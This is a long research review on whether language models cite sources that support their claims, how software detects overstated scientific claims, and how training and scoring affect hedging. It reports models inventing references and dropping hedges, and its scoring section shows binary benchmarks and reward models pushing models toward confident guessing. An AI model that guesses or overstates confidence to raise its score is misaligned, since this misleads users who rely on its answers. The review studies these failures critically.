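In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a system called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources that models cite support their medical answers. They collected 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, and five models answered all 1,200 questions and listed sources for each answer. GPT-4 then split the answers into separate statements and checked each statement against every source in the same answer.

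| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The four models without search had to write web addresses from memory, and many of the addresses did not work. Of the links that did work, between 44% and 68% supported none of the statements in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

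The 69% for GPT-4 with search reflects both missing sources and sources that didn't support the model's statements. The model gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them, and Wu and colleagues counted every statement in those answers as unsupported. If these answers were about as long as the others, then roughly 87% of the statements in answers with sources had support. The unsupported 13% or so are more dangerous than the statements in answers without sources, because a reader can see at once when sources are missing. But the scoring was lenient, since a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even one the model had cited for something else.

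Support also depended on the question. The cited sources fully supported about 80% of the search model's answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. A single web page can often answer a question written from a patient leaflet, whereas Reddit users ask about several things at once.

Three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources to check GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 85% of the time on average, as often as the doctors agreed with one another, so it was about as reliable as a fourth doctor would have been. It agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, but a majority verdict is easier to agree with than one person's opinion. *Nature Communications* published the framework as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025).

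### Research agents that write cited reports

A research agent is a model that runs many searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. DeepResearch Bench, which Du and colleagues released in 2025, tests these agents on 100 doctoral-level research tasks. One of its scores is citation accuracy, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines as the percentage of citations that correctly support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

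The same paper summarises a harder test from 2026, DRACO, which took 100 tasks from real use of the search company Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two areas where the systems did worst.

Citation accuracy leaves out statements that have no citation. ReportBench, another benchmark from 2025, checks cited statements against their sources and looks up uncited ones on the web, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

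Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and a set of hard search puzzles. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. A model judge made the last two decisions. These are nine of the 14 models:

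| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

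GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a page about the right subject, so a reader who clicks on one may stop checking there. But more than half the time, the judge did not find the claim on the page. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5.

These scores are far below the 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, although the models are newer and some of the questions are the same. Models are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, so stricter scoring probably explains much of the gap. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a model wrote two sentences of its own reasoning and then one sentence with a source, the judge compared all three with the source. This rule penalises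 models that put one citation at the end of a paragraph, so it may have affected the models' ranking as well as their scores. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

They also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supported the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supported the claim |
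|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links stayed relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages in its input mixes up which page a claim came from. This is plausible, but an agent that searches for longer may also write longer reports with more precise claims, which are harder to support. Claude's samples also look small. At 70 calls, 97.9% of its links were relevant and 61.7% supported the claim, which would match 46 and 29 out of 47 citations. If there were only about 50 citations at each level, chance alone could move a score by 14 points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain a decline as steep as GPT-5.4's.

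Some research systems divide the work among several agents, and one agent may introduce a mistake when it summarises a page for another. To find the agent responsible, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from each agent's output in three open-source systems and checks them one agent at a time.

Evaluators have also begun to study whether agents leave out contrary evidence. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions two such projects. In one, DeepHalluBench, agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. The other compares the evidence an agent has read with the evidence in a fixed pool of documents. If an agent finds five news stories about the successful migraine trial before the report of a failed one, it could write a lopsided account in which every citation is accurate.

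### OpenScholar

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system specifically for questions about scientific literature. *Nature* published the work in February 2026, as the Allen Institute for AI, which helped to build it, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026). OpenScholar works in four steps:

1. **Retrieval.** It searches 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words, along with the Semantic Scholar database and the web. A ranking model then picks the most useful passages, with at most three from any one paper. For questions that need several papers, ten passages go to the model that writes the answer.
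2. **Drafting.** The model writes an answer in which each citation points to a particular passage.
3. **Self-feedback.** The model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it covers only one kind of experiment. It revises the draft after each comment and searches again if something is missing.
4. **Citation checking.** The model looks for claims that need a source but have none, and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

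The ranking gives extra weight to papers with many citations, which may strengthen models' tendency to cite famous work. When the model checks citations and finds a claim without a source, it adds a source and leaves the claim as strong as before, although weakening it might be better.

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues compiled ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. The table gives citation F1, out of 100, for the questions that require several papers. OpenScholar can use different models to write its answers, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model with 8 billion weights that the team fine-tuned for this. PaperQA2 is a rival system.

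| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

GPT-4o alone scored almost nothing, largely because most of the papers it named did not exist. Giving it retrieved passages produced most of the improvement in three of the four sets, and the rest of OpenScholar's procedure added between 6 and 22 points. PaperQA2 cited its sources about as well as, or better than, OpenScholar with the small model. OpenScholar did better on correctness, scoring 51.1 to PaperQA2's 45.6 on the computer science questions.

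Asai and colleagues also compared OpenScholar with expert writers. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions, spending just under an hour on each, and 16 scientists compared their answers with the systems' answers. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 51% of the time when it used the small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answer only about a third of the time when it worked without OpenScholar.

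Length may explain part of this result. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. The published paper attributes OpenScholar's advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. A scientist can also prefer an answer without checking its references. Asai and colleagues state separately, however, that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts'. According to Nature Asia (2026), they also emphasise that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

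### How often do people misquote their sources?

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of medical writing that had compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources. (A "quotation" here is any claim an author attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words.) They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. The studies differed so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

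About half of the errors were major, meaning the quotation seriously misrepresented its source. In one case, authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory, and cited works that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Secondary quotations made up 5.3% of all quotations in the 18 studies that counted them.

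Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total at 25.4% and major errors at 11.9%. These figures were too high because many of the older studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors quote each reference 1.56 times on average. If 100 references produce 156 quotations and 25 of these are wrong, the rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas corrected the studies in their first review, the total fell to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and got 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over about 40 years, so the fall since 2015 does not mean that authors became more careful.

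Most of the models' failure rates measure something different from the human studies' 17%. SourceCheckup's 31% isn't comparable because it includes statements in answers without any sources, and none of the human studies counted claims that needed a citation but lacked one. Citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench is a closer match, and the agents' failure rates there ranged from 6% to 22%, which spans the human figure. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the leading models failed 23% to 61% of the time, which looks much worse, but no one has applied their scoring rules to journal articles.

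The comparison is unfair to people because researchers often count it as an error when a person cites a secondary source instead of the original, whereas an agent that cites a news story about the migraine trial passes if the story contains the claim. It is also unfair to models, because people writing journal articles usually had months to work, and editors and reviewers to catch mistakes. OpenScholar's comparison is fairer because the experts answered the same questions as the models, though they worked quickly and without an editor. The most convincing test would give the same raters cited texts by people and models on the same topics, without telling them who wrote which.

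Such a test will become harder to run. Baethge and Jergas, whose review covers quotations from 1984 to 2022, suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has hardly affected.

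## Can software tell when a claim is too strong?

Software can tell roughly when a claim is too strong. It separates blatant exaggerations from careful claims fairly well, but it often misses small changes such as a dropped "may", and some of the newest scores don't measure needless caution.

Researchers have tried three designs. Some programs label how strong each sentence is and compare the labels. Others match a finding with its retelling and rate how much has changed. The most recent programs look up the evidence in the body of a paper and score the paper's claims against it, and only these can catch authors who overstate their own results.

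### Labelling each sentence

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared press releases with the abstracts of the papers they announced. They used four levels of claim strength, shown here with examples from the migraine trial:

| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "The tablet had no effect on migraine days." |
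| 1 | Correlation | "Women who slept longer had fewer migraine days." |
| 2 | Conditional causation | "The tablet may reduce migraine days." |
| 3 | Direct causation | "The tablet reduces migraine days." |

A press release exaggerates if it states its main finding at a higher level than the abstract does, and downplays the finding if it states it at a lower one. "Sleeping longer prevents migraine" is an exaggeration because it raises the authors' statement from level 1 to level 3. But "The tablet may reduce migraine days in adults" counts as unchanged, because the levels don't measure scope.

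Wright and Augenstein used 663 pairs of sentences, one from a press release and one from the paper's abstract, that Sumner's and Bratton's teams had coded by hand. The press release exaggerated in 144 pairs, downplayed in 113 and matched the abstract in 406. They first used a small language model to classify each pair directly. Given the scientists' and reporters' claims, the model filled the blank in "The reporters claims are …". A word such as "mistaken" counted as exaggeration, and "preliminary" as downplaying. The best version had an average F1 of 0.47 across the three verdicts, compared with about 0.25 for a program that always answered "same". Labelling the claim strength of each sentence separately and then comparing the levels worked better, with an F1 of up to 0.61, but this method had an advantage because the correct verdicts also came from comparing levels.

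The programs made the most mistakes with direct causal claims, especially when one text said that something "may" have an effect and the other said that it does. They were best at recognising correlations. So they would probably catch the false claim about sleep more reliably than the missing "may" in the claim about the tablet.

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate, on a six-point scale, how certain the findings in abstracts and news stories sounded. The number of hedges in a sentence had a correlation of only 0.55 with these ratings, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation. For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains none of the hedges on Pei and Jurgens's list but plainly expresses doubt.

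The annotators also marked what each expression of doubt was about. Ratings of overall certainty were much lower when the doubt was about whether an effect exists or what people should do, but differed little when it was about a number or the size of an effect. A program that counts hedges treats all these doubts alike.

Pei and Jurgens then trained a classifier on the ratings. On randomly drawn findings, its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.57. A simpler program that used only the frequency of each hedge had a correlation of −0.02, largely because few of these findings contained a hedge.

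### Matching a finding with its retelling

Comparing two labels makes sense only if the sentences report the same finding. In his thesis, Wright argues that a verdict of true or false misses many of the subtle changes common in science journalism. He proposes that software first identify texts that discuss the same information and then measure how it changes between them. SPICED, a dataset of findings matched with paraphrases, serves this purpose. Wright uses it to study how media outlets and social media accounts change scientific information and to find evidence for fact-checking.

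Matching sentences in an abstract with their retellings in the news is difficult. Pei and Jurgens matched sentences by their words, after removing common words and endings. They required at least three shared words and a Jaccard similarity above 0.3, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences. Suppose a sentence in the abstract is reduced to *tablet, reduce, migraine, day, women, age, 40, 60* and one in a news story to *new, tablet, cut, migraine, day, women*. They share four of ten distinct words, so the similarity is 0.4 and the sentences match. "Pill eases headaches" shares no words with the abstract, so the program would miss it. Pei and Jurgens checked 70 matches by hand and found that 63 were correct, but this check couldn't show how many retellings the program had missed.

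Across 6,586 matched pairs of findings, the news versions sounded slightly less certain than the abstracts. This doesn't contradict the counts of exaggerated press releases, since a journalist can report a correlation as a cause and still write "roughly". The word matching may also have missed the most freely rewritten findings, where exaggeration could be more common.

A rating of how much information changed also doesn't measure exaggeration. If one news story extends the migraine result to all adults and another wrongly limits it to women over 50, both change the finding, but only the first overstates it.

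### Checking a claim against the paper's own evidence

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system that compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body. They developed it in five steps:

1. **Collecting papers.** They took 659 papers submitted to ICLR and 213 submitted to NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences, along with their peer reviews. They kept only papers to which all the reviewers had given the same overall score.
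2. **Finding claims.** Eight language models voted on which sentences stated the authors' own contributions. This produced 10,641 claims.
3. **Finding evidence.** The models chose the sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim, again by majority vote. Three of the models could read only text, so the other five judged the images.
4. **Scoring.** Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It first used only the paper, and then scored the claim again with each peer review in its input.
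5. **Training.** The researchers fine-tuned one model to retrieve evidence and another to score claims and explain the scores.

They call the effect of the fourth step's reviews "calibration". The reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average, but scores rose in 73% of cases where a model had first given a claim less than 0.3, and fell in 79% of cases where it had first given at least 0.7. The models also agreed more closely after reading the reviews. Some of this movement towards the middle might have happened without any reviews, since extreme scores tend to become less extreme when anyone repeats a rough judgement.

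After training, the retriever's 20 highest-ranked passages contained 48% of the supporting evidence, up from 41%. The average test claim had about 23 pieces of supporting evidence, so a perfect retriever would have found most of them in its top 20.

To evaluate the scorer, James and colleagues compared its scores with the average scores of the eight models. Their main measure was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

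CCC = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and μₓ and μᵧ are their averages. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 and a scorer always scores 0.3 higher than the panel. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the CCC is 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47.

| Scorer | CCC | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
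| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text and images | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The trained model did better than much larger ones, but it was the only one trained on the panel's scores. The table therefore shows how well each scorer predicts the scores of eight other models. There is much less evidence from people. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training each rated 30 claims, and the agreement between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is encouraging, but with so few claims, a few different ratings could change the figure noticeably.

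The scorer's task was also easier in this test than it would be in use, because it received the evidence the panel had selected, not what the retriever had found. The instructions for both steps asked for evidence that *supports* the claim. "All participants were women" doesn't support a claim about adults, so a model might leave it out, and the scorer would then lack the evidence that the claim is too broad.

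### Scoring one claim by hand

Suppose again that the migraine authors had ended their abstract with "The tablet is an effective long-term treatment for migraine." Under the instructions that James and colleagues gave the models, a score of 0 means no exaggeration, and 1 means a major exaggeration or strong misrepresentation of the evidence. Here is how the claim compares with the trial:

| Words in the claim | Evidence | Supported? |
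|---|---|---|
| "effective" | 1.2 fewer migraine days a month, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.3 | Partly |
| "long-term" | 12 weeks of treatment | No |
| "for migraine" | Only women aged 40 to 60 took part | Only for that group |

The women on the tablet had fewer migraine days, so the claim has some support. A score of 0.8 seems reasonable, but so do 0.7 and 0.9, because the instructions don't specify how much an unsupported "long-term" should add. If two of the eight models gave 0.9, four gave 0.8 and two gave 0.7, their average would be 0.8. A trained scorer that answered 0.65 would then be off by 0.15, about its usual error.

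That is accurate enough to separate this sentence from the authors' original conclusion, but not to rank two moderately overstated claims. James and colleagues separated four wordings of one claim in this way, all based on the same evidence from a paper about sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent sentences). One wording, "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at a certain point, scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no proof. Another, "Our observations suggest" that movement towards this point is "one of several dynamics", scored 0.1.

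### What limits the scores

Any program that learns from people's ratings inherits their disagreements. Pei and Jurgens kept only annotators who did well in training and had them discuss practice examples over several rounds, but the annotators' agreement on certainty still reached only 0.67. The readers in Belem and colleagues' study had less preparation and agreed far less.

Scores for single sentences are also crowded near the top of the scale. In an earlier study that Pei and Jurgens cite, 87% of the data were labelled very certain. When James and colleagues applied the certainty measure to their own collection, they found mostly confident language, whether or not the claims were overstated. If a classifier already gives "The tablet reduces migraine days" nearly the highest score, the score can't rise much when "clearly" is added. This is a reason to have a judge compare two versions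 side by side, as Belem and colleagues did.

Model judges may share the biases of the models they score. *RIGOURATE* used a panel of eight models partly to reduce this problem. Removing any one model changed the average score by less than 0.02, which shows only that no single model dominated. If all eight treat "reduces" as an ordinary way to report one trial, averaging won't correct the mistake.

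Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, measured one such bias. They had five models write summaries and then score them, along with summaries written by people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human summaries led Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.49 points for faithfulness when they excluded each model's scores for its own summaries, but by only 0.26 when they included them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these scores can't remove biases that models acquired from similar training.

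Peer reviews are an imperfect standard too. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, so James and colleagues selected papers whose reviewers gave identical overall scores. But two reviewers can both give a paper a 6 for different reasons, and neither may have checked the sentence that a model is scoring. A request for another experiment may mean that a claim is too strong, or only that the reviewer was curious. The selection also leaves out papers on which reviewers' scores differed, where a second opinion on the claims might be most useful. James and colleagues say that a high score should prompt closer human review and not be a basis for rejection.

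### Why a benchmark must penalize both errors

*RIGOURATE*'s scale has no score for a claim that is too weak. "The tablet might conceivably have some effect" would presumably score close to 0, as would an accurate report of the trial. An author trying to improve the score could therefore hedge every sentence. AI reviewers' preference for added qualifications would give the author another reason to hedge.

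Suppose a benchmark contains ten findings. The evidence for five of them is strong enough for "does", and the evidence for the other five supports only "may". Three models report all ten:

| Model's habit | Overstated | Understated | Error rate, overstatement only | Error rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "may" | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Always writes "does" | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs the evidence, with two slips | 1 | 1 | 10% | 20% |

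A benchmark that counts only overstatement gives a perfect score to a model that always writes "may". If it also counts understatement, the model that fits its wording to the evidence scores highest.

The two errors need not count equally. If a model loses *a* points for each overstatement and *b* points for each understatement, the model that always hedges loses 5*b* points and the one that weighs the evidence loses *a* + *b*. The model that always hedges still scores better when *a* is more than four times *b*. An evaluator of advice on drugs in pregnancy may well want to penalize overstatement that heavily, but should then report the two error rates separately so that readers can see how a model got its score.

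A benchmark has to include well-established findings. If the evidence for all ten findings supported only "may", a model that always hedged would make no errors, however the errors were weighted. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a set of audits that covers both settled and controversial topics. In its audit of controversial topics, a program counts the answers that contain no hedges and tests whether they make up more than 33% of all answers. A model that put "perhaps" in every answer would pass that audit, so auditors would have to check its answers on settled topics to detect the habit.

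Even a balanced count of "may" and "does" would miss a qualification that the evidence doesn't support. For example, "The tablet reduces migraine days, although many women left the trial early" keeps the firm verb but adds a false doubt if nobody left early. To catch this, an evaluator has to check both the findings and the qualifications against the evidence. Wright and Augenstein's labels penalize both exaggeration and downplaying, but they would miss the false doubt because they record only the strength of the main claim.

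### How 2026 summarization benchmarks test hedges

The most direct test, *Possible or Definite?* (2026), examines whether models preserve uncertainty about diagnoses when they revise or summarize clinical text. With the standard instructions, three models kept the original level of uncertainty for only 34% to 46% of the uncertain diagnoses and other uncertain clinical items that they retained. They stated 38% to 45% of these items as definite. When the models changed the level of uncertainty, they nearly always removed it completely rather than making a smaller shift, such as from "probable" to "possible".

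Other benchmarks give a model judge a checklist. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses one with six questions about certainty. Four are about overstatement, such as whether the summary omits "may" or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Another is about whether the summary reports probabilities accurately, which could catch errors in either direction, and the last is about who made the claim. No question directly covers whether the summary added a doubt that was not in the source, so a summary that hedged everything could do well on most of the list.

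Counting hedges before and after summarizing requires no judge, but the result depends on which words count as hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that, overall, when software shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became less common, while formal ones increased by a smaller amount. A researcher who counted only the formal hedges would have concluded that the summaries were more cautious than the speakers.

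*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* asks models to preserve hedges but doesn't score this separately. In one of its five tasks, models summarize scientific papers for general readers. The prompt tells them not to strengthen claims, for example by writing "causes" where the paper says "may be associated with". Human and model judges rated the summaries for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Dropping a "may" could lower the faithfulness score, but so could a wrong date, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two errors. Across the five tasks, human judges ranked the human summaries above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. The human summaries also scored higher for faithfulness, but this doesn't show that they preserved more hedges.

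The same study shows that changing the evidence used to check summaries can reverse a result. When Liu and colleagues checked the science summaries only against the papers, the human ones scored 0.69 for factual accuracy and the models' scored 0.72 to 0.75. The human writers had often added true background that wasn't in the paper, and the check counted it as unsupported. When the researchers also allowed evidence from the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models'.

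## Can training make models keep to these norms?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its chance of being right and reduce the number of false statements in its answers. Researchers have shown both mainly on questions with a known answer. It is much less clear whether training can make a model keep a paper's hedges or limit a claim to the group studied, such as women aged 40 to 60, because the main training methods reward something else.

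### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revised version as organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An earlier update, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

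Some of the Spec's rules are easier to override than others. According to Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made avoiding factual errors a user-level rule but expressing uncertainty only a guideline. Users can explicitly override a user-level rule, while a guideline is a weak default that even implicit signals can override, Zvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He finds the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

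The February 2025 version also ranked the possible outcomes of asking a model a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes sense for a question about the number of chromosomes in a fern, but not for the migraine trial, where the hedged answer, "The tablet may reduce migraine days", is the best one available.

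Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets a standard closer to the scientific one. It says Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which would cover citing a successful migraine trial while omitting a failed one. It calls deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a violation of its honesty norms.

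However, these norms apply only to sincere assertions. If a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, both know that the essay doesn't express Claude's own view, so it doesn't break the norms. A summary for a patient is clearly a sincere assertion, but an abstract that Claude drafts for the migraine researchers is harder to classify, because they will publish it as their own claim. Anthropic's honesty section also has no rules about references or about which words suit which grade of evidence, and the company leaves how to weigh search results to separate guidelines.

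Both companies present these documents as aims. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from its constitution. OpenAI also has tests for how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes them as covering honesty and factuality, among many other subjects.

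### Why scoring rewards guessing

A model can learn to make unsupported claims in two stages of training, the first of which is pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that even a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from patterns in the training text. The rate of these falsehoods is close to the share of such facts that appear only once in that text. By the same analysis, there is no statistical reason for pretraining to lead to invented references to publications that appear many times, which fits the finding that models recall famous papers far better than obscure ones.

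Later training could correct the habit, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that it often reinforces it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 50 of the answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

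| Model's habit | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Admits what it doesn't know | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If false statements aren't penalized, the model that made 40 of them scores higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the general argument that an abstention always scores zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. For example, if a model has about a one in ten chance of getting a reference's title, journal and year all right, writing the reference earns about 0.1 points on average, while admitting that it can't recall one earns nothing.

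Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold in the test's instructions. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it, but at 50% the answer is worth −1 and the model should decline. This is the same threshold that applies to someone who acts on a scientific claim when a mistake would do three times as much harm as being right would do good.

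OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it announced the paper. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the dominant benchmarks are scored. They think adding a hallucination test would do little while the existing benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

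Training experiments support the argument about rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a model earned a reward only for right answers, its accuracy rose, but it completely stopped abstaining and gave many false answers.

The proposal is limited for scientific claims because it gives a model only two options, to answer or to decline, and neither expresses the uncertainty of "may". A test could penalize errors heavily and still mark "The tablet reduces migraine days" as correct when the evidence only supports "may reduce". To reward the more careful wording, graders would have to decide how strong a claim the evidence supports and score the answer against that.

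### Do raters prefer confident text?

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers. If raters prefer confident answers, this process will make the model more likely to produce them.

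*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one with hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* supports only part of this. It compared how often hedges and boosters (words like "definitely") appeared in answers that people had chosen and in those they had rejected. These raters were biased against hedges but did not favor boosters, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers.

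The same study found this pattern in a reward model. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with boosters scored 0.82, and hedged statements scored lower than both. Training on such scores would favour "The tablet reduces migraine days" over both "The tablet may reduce migraine days" and "The tablet definitely reduces migraine days". This predicts a preference for plain statements rather than general overconfidence, which fits the way models drop a "may" when they rewrite a finding. But the reward model's low score for boosters doesn't explain why the study also found that models trained on human preferences used more boosters than hedges, while the versions without this training used more hedges than boosters.

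Reward models favour high confidence when a model states it as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the preference more strictly. A capable reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has the same ranking but also includes the option of giving no answer. All the reward models tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. The researchers reduced this bias with their own method, so developers who look for the problem can address it.

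These experiments used short expressions such as "I'm not sure", mostly on questions with a right answer. No rater compared two summaries of a clinical trial, and one who knew medicine might well prefer the summary that used "may".

### Preference training for factual accuracy

A developer can keep the comparison of pairs but replace human taste with a check of the facts. Katherine Tian and colleagues did this in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, with Llama models of 7 billion weights. They proceeded in four steps:

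1. The model wrote several answers to the same request, for example for a biography.
2. Another model split each answer into separate claims.
3. The researchers scored the claims in one of two ways. They either checked them against Wikipedia, or turned each claim into a question, put it to the model many times and measured how consistently it gave the same answer.
4. They paired the answers and trained the model to make the one with the higher average score more likely and the other less likely.

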